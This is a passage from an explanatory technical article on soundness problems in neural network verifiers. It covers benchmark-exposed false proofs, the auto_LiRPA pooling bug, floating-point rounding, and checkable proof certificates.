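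Steps 2 and 3 work against each other, because the network has to be wrong at one point and right almost everywhere around it. Training struggled to converge when it used only the newest attack points, so Zhou and colleagues kept those from the last 300 rounds. This produced 206 hidden witnesses in 26 small networks. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the witnesses were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from inputs that get the right label. The witnesses are hard for attacks to find because they are so close to the boundary.

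Any proof that one of these boxes contains no witness is false. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of false proofs.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
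| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

The last two tools couldn't run the vision transformers, so they had fewer chances to fail. A verifier can also avoid false proofs by returning "unknown", and most tools found few of the hidden witnesses.

All the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from one bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools used to compute bounds. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which slide a window across an image and output the mean of the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so its bounds for the benchmark's networks were incorrect, and it gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. These two leading verifiers had agreed on the same false answers, so agreement between tools is weak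 evidence when they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi.

When the competition added SoundnessBench in 2025, α,β-CROWN found witnesses for all 50 of the benchmark's false claims. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, which may have helped. NeuralSAT found 30 witnesses and CORA found none.

The SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers, because its designer, Edoardo Manino, knew which of its underlying formulas were satisfiable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v units. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs encode a satisfying assignment, and the second becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A witness must make the first output at least 1 without making the second positive. The benchmark can therefore expose false proofs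 on satisfiable formulas and false claims of a violation on unsatisfiable ones.

In 2025 SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on this benchmark and the other tools gave none. SobolBox also had no correct proofs. If it had reported a proof after every failed search, it would have been right about the unsatisfiable formulas, so most of the 33 were probably invalid witnesses. A numerical optimiser can easily return 0.9999999 where the network requires 1. For 2026 SobolBox's developer added a search mode that rounds the inputs on such problems.

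SAT ReLU contains only fully connected ReLU networks, so it couldn't have revealed the pooling bug. More generally, passing tests can't prove that a verifier never proves a false claim, because that is itself a universal claim.

A verifier can also test its bounds while it runs. ACT, a 2026 entrant, runs sampled inputs through the network and checks that the values lie within the computed bounds. On the example network, a faulty limit of a + b ≤ 0.8 would fail this test at (1, 0), where a + b = 1. But the test misses a bound that is wrong only for rare inputs.

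### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even a verifier without bugs can prove something false about the network that actually runs, because most proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, it never falls as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994.

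Rounding inside the verifier can also cause errors. The earlier proof that divided the square into four strips gave W an upper limit of exactly 0 on two of them. If the true limit had been 10^(−9), rounding could have turned it into 0 and produced a false proof. To prevent this, a verifier can round every upper limit up and every lower limit down. PyRAT's developers report that its bounds account for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU.

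A proof covers rounding in the network itself only if its margin is larger than the total rounding error. W never exceeds −0.2, and 32-bit rounding changes it by less than 10^(−6), so W stays inactive whatever the order of the additions. In large networks the errors accumulate over many operations, and 16-bit and 8-bit formats round much more coarsely. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which the discrepancies were large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs.

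Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, so a proof over real numbers with a wide margin is currently more practical for larger networks.

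### Proofs that another program can check

Proving that a verifier has no bugs would solve part of the problem, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as nearly infeasible for a mature verifier. Developers can also now build new verifiers quickly. One team used the AI programming tool Claude Code to build vibecheck in two months, and the verifier came second in the 2026 competition.

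A verifier can record its proof as a certificate that a much simpler program, the proof checker, can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree of case splits with a list of multipliers for the linear inequalities that hold in each closed case. The inequalities describe the input domain, the unit states fixed by the splits, the relaxations of other units, and the assumption that a witness exists.

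*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives the check for one case. The checker writes every inequality in the form "expression ≤ number", multiplies each by its multiplier and adds them up. It accepts the case if no multiplier is negative, all the variables cancel, and the result is impossible, such as 0 ≤ −1. By the Farkas lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

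Here are certificates for the three cases that proved W inactive. In each, the last inequality is the assumption that W is at least 0.

| Case | Inequalities | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c off | a ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2; x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≥ 0; a ≥ 6/5 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0 ≤ −1/5 |
| c on, a off | x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≤ 1; x1 + x2 ≥ 11/5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −1/5 |
| c on, a on | x1 ≤ 1; 2x1 ≥ 11/5 | 2, 1 | 0 ≤ −1/5 |

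In the last row, doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives 2x1 ≤ 2, which contradicts 2x1 ≥ 11/5. The first row uses the triangle relaxation of a, which is valid because x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. The certificate has to prove these bounds too, using multipliers that derive one inequality from others. The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover the whole domain.

The checker uses exact fractions because floating-point arithmetic can't distinguish variables that cancel from variables that almost cancel. Every 32-bit weight is an exact fraction, so the checker can use the network's stored weights without rounding. The verifier may search in floating-point arithmetic, but it has to convert its multipliers to exact fractions. If a proof needs a multiplier of 1/3 and the certificate contains 0.3333333, a small remainder is left and the checker rejects the case.

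The certificate for a single case can be short. Gokavarapu proves that d + 1 nonzero multipliers are always enough for d variables, and the first row above uses four multipliers for three variables. The total size depends mainly on the number of cases, which can grow exponentially with the number of units, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out for Marabou's proofs. If half of the 1.1 billion subproblems for the drone controller in *Clip-and-Verify* were closed cases and each needed 100 bytes, the certificate would be 55 gigabytes, while a counterexample would have been a single starting state.

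Certificates can be shorter if they also record intermediate results, or lemmas. In a small example from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, two lemmas prove the claim without a case split. But unless NP = coNP, some true claims have no short certificate of any kind.

Checking a certificate should usually take less time than finding the proof, because the checker doesn't have to choose splits or search for multipliers. But it still has to process every closed case, and arithmetic on exact fractions with many digits is slow.

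*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a solver for logic formulas and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker can read. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases and significantly outperformed other tools that produce comparable proofs. It also uses the proofs to speed up its search. If a contradiction doesn't use the constraint from a split, it holds on both sides of that split, so the verifier can rule out both at once.

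With certificates, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou, and researchers later built a separate one in Imandra, a language suited to proving programs correct. A checker needs to derive the inequalities from the network file itself, because if it copied them from the verifier, it could accept a proof based on the faulty pooling bounds. Even a correct certificate of this kind describes the network over real numbers, so it doesn't account for rounding when the network runs.

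Kaulen and colleagues say that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require certificates for proofs, but the 2026 rules still awarded full points for proofs without them. Isac and colleagues note that only a few verifiers can produce certificates, and most of these use their own formats. Methods with probabilistic guarantees, such as the one in NNV, will be harder to include, because *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* predicts that their checkers will need formal libraries for probability theory.
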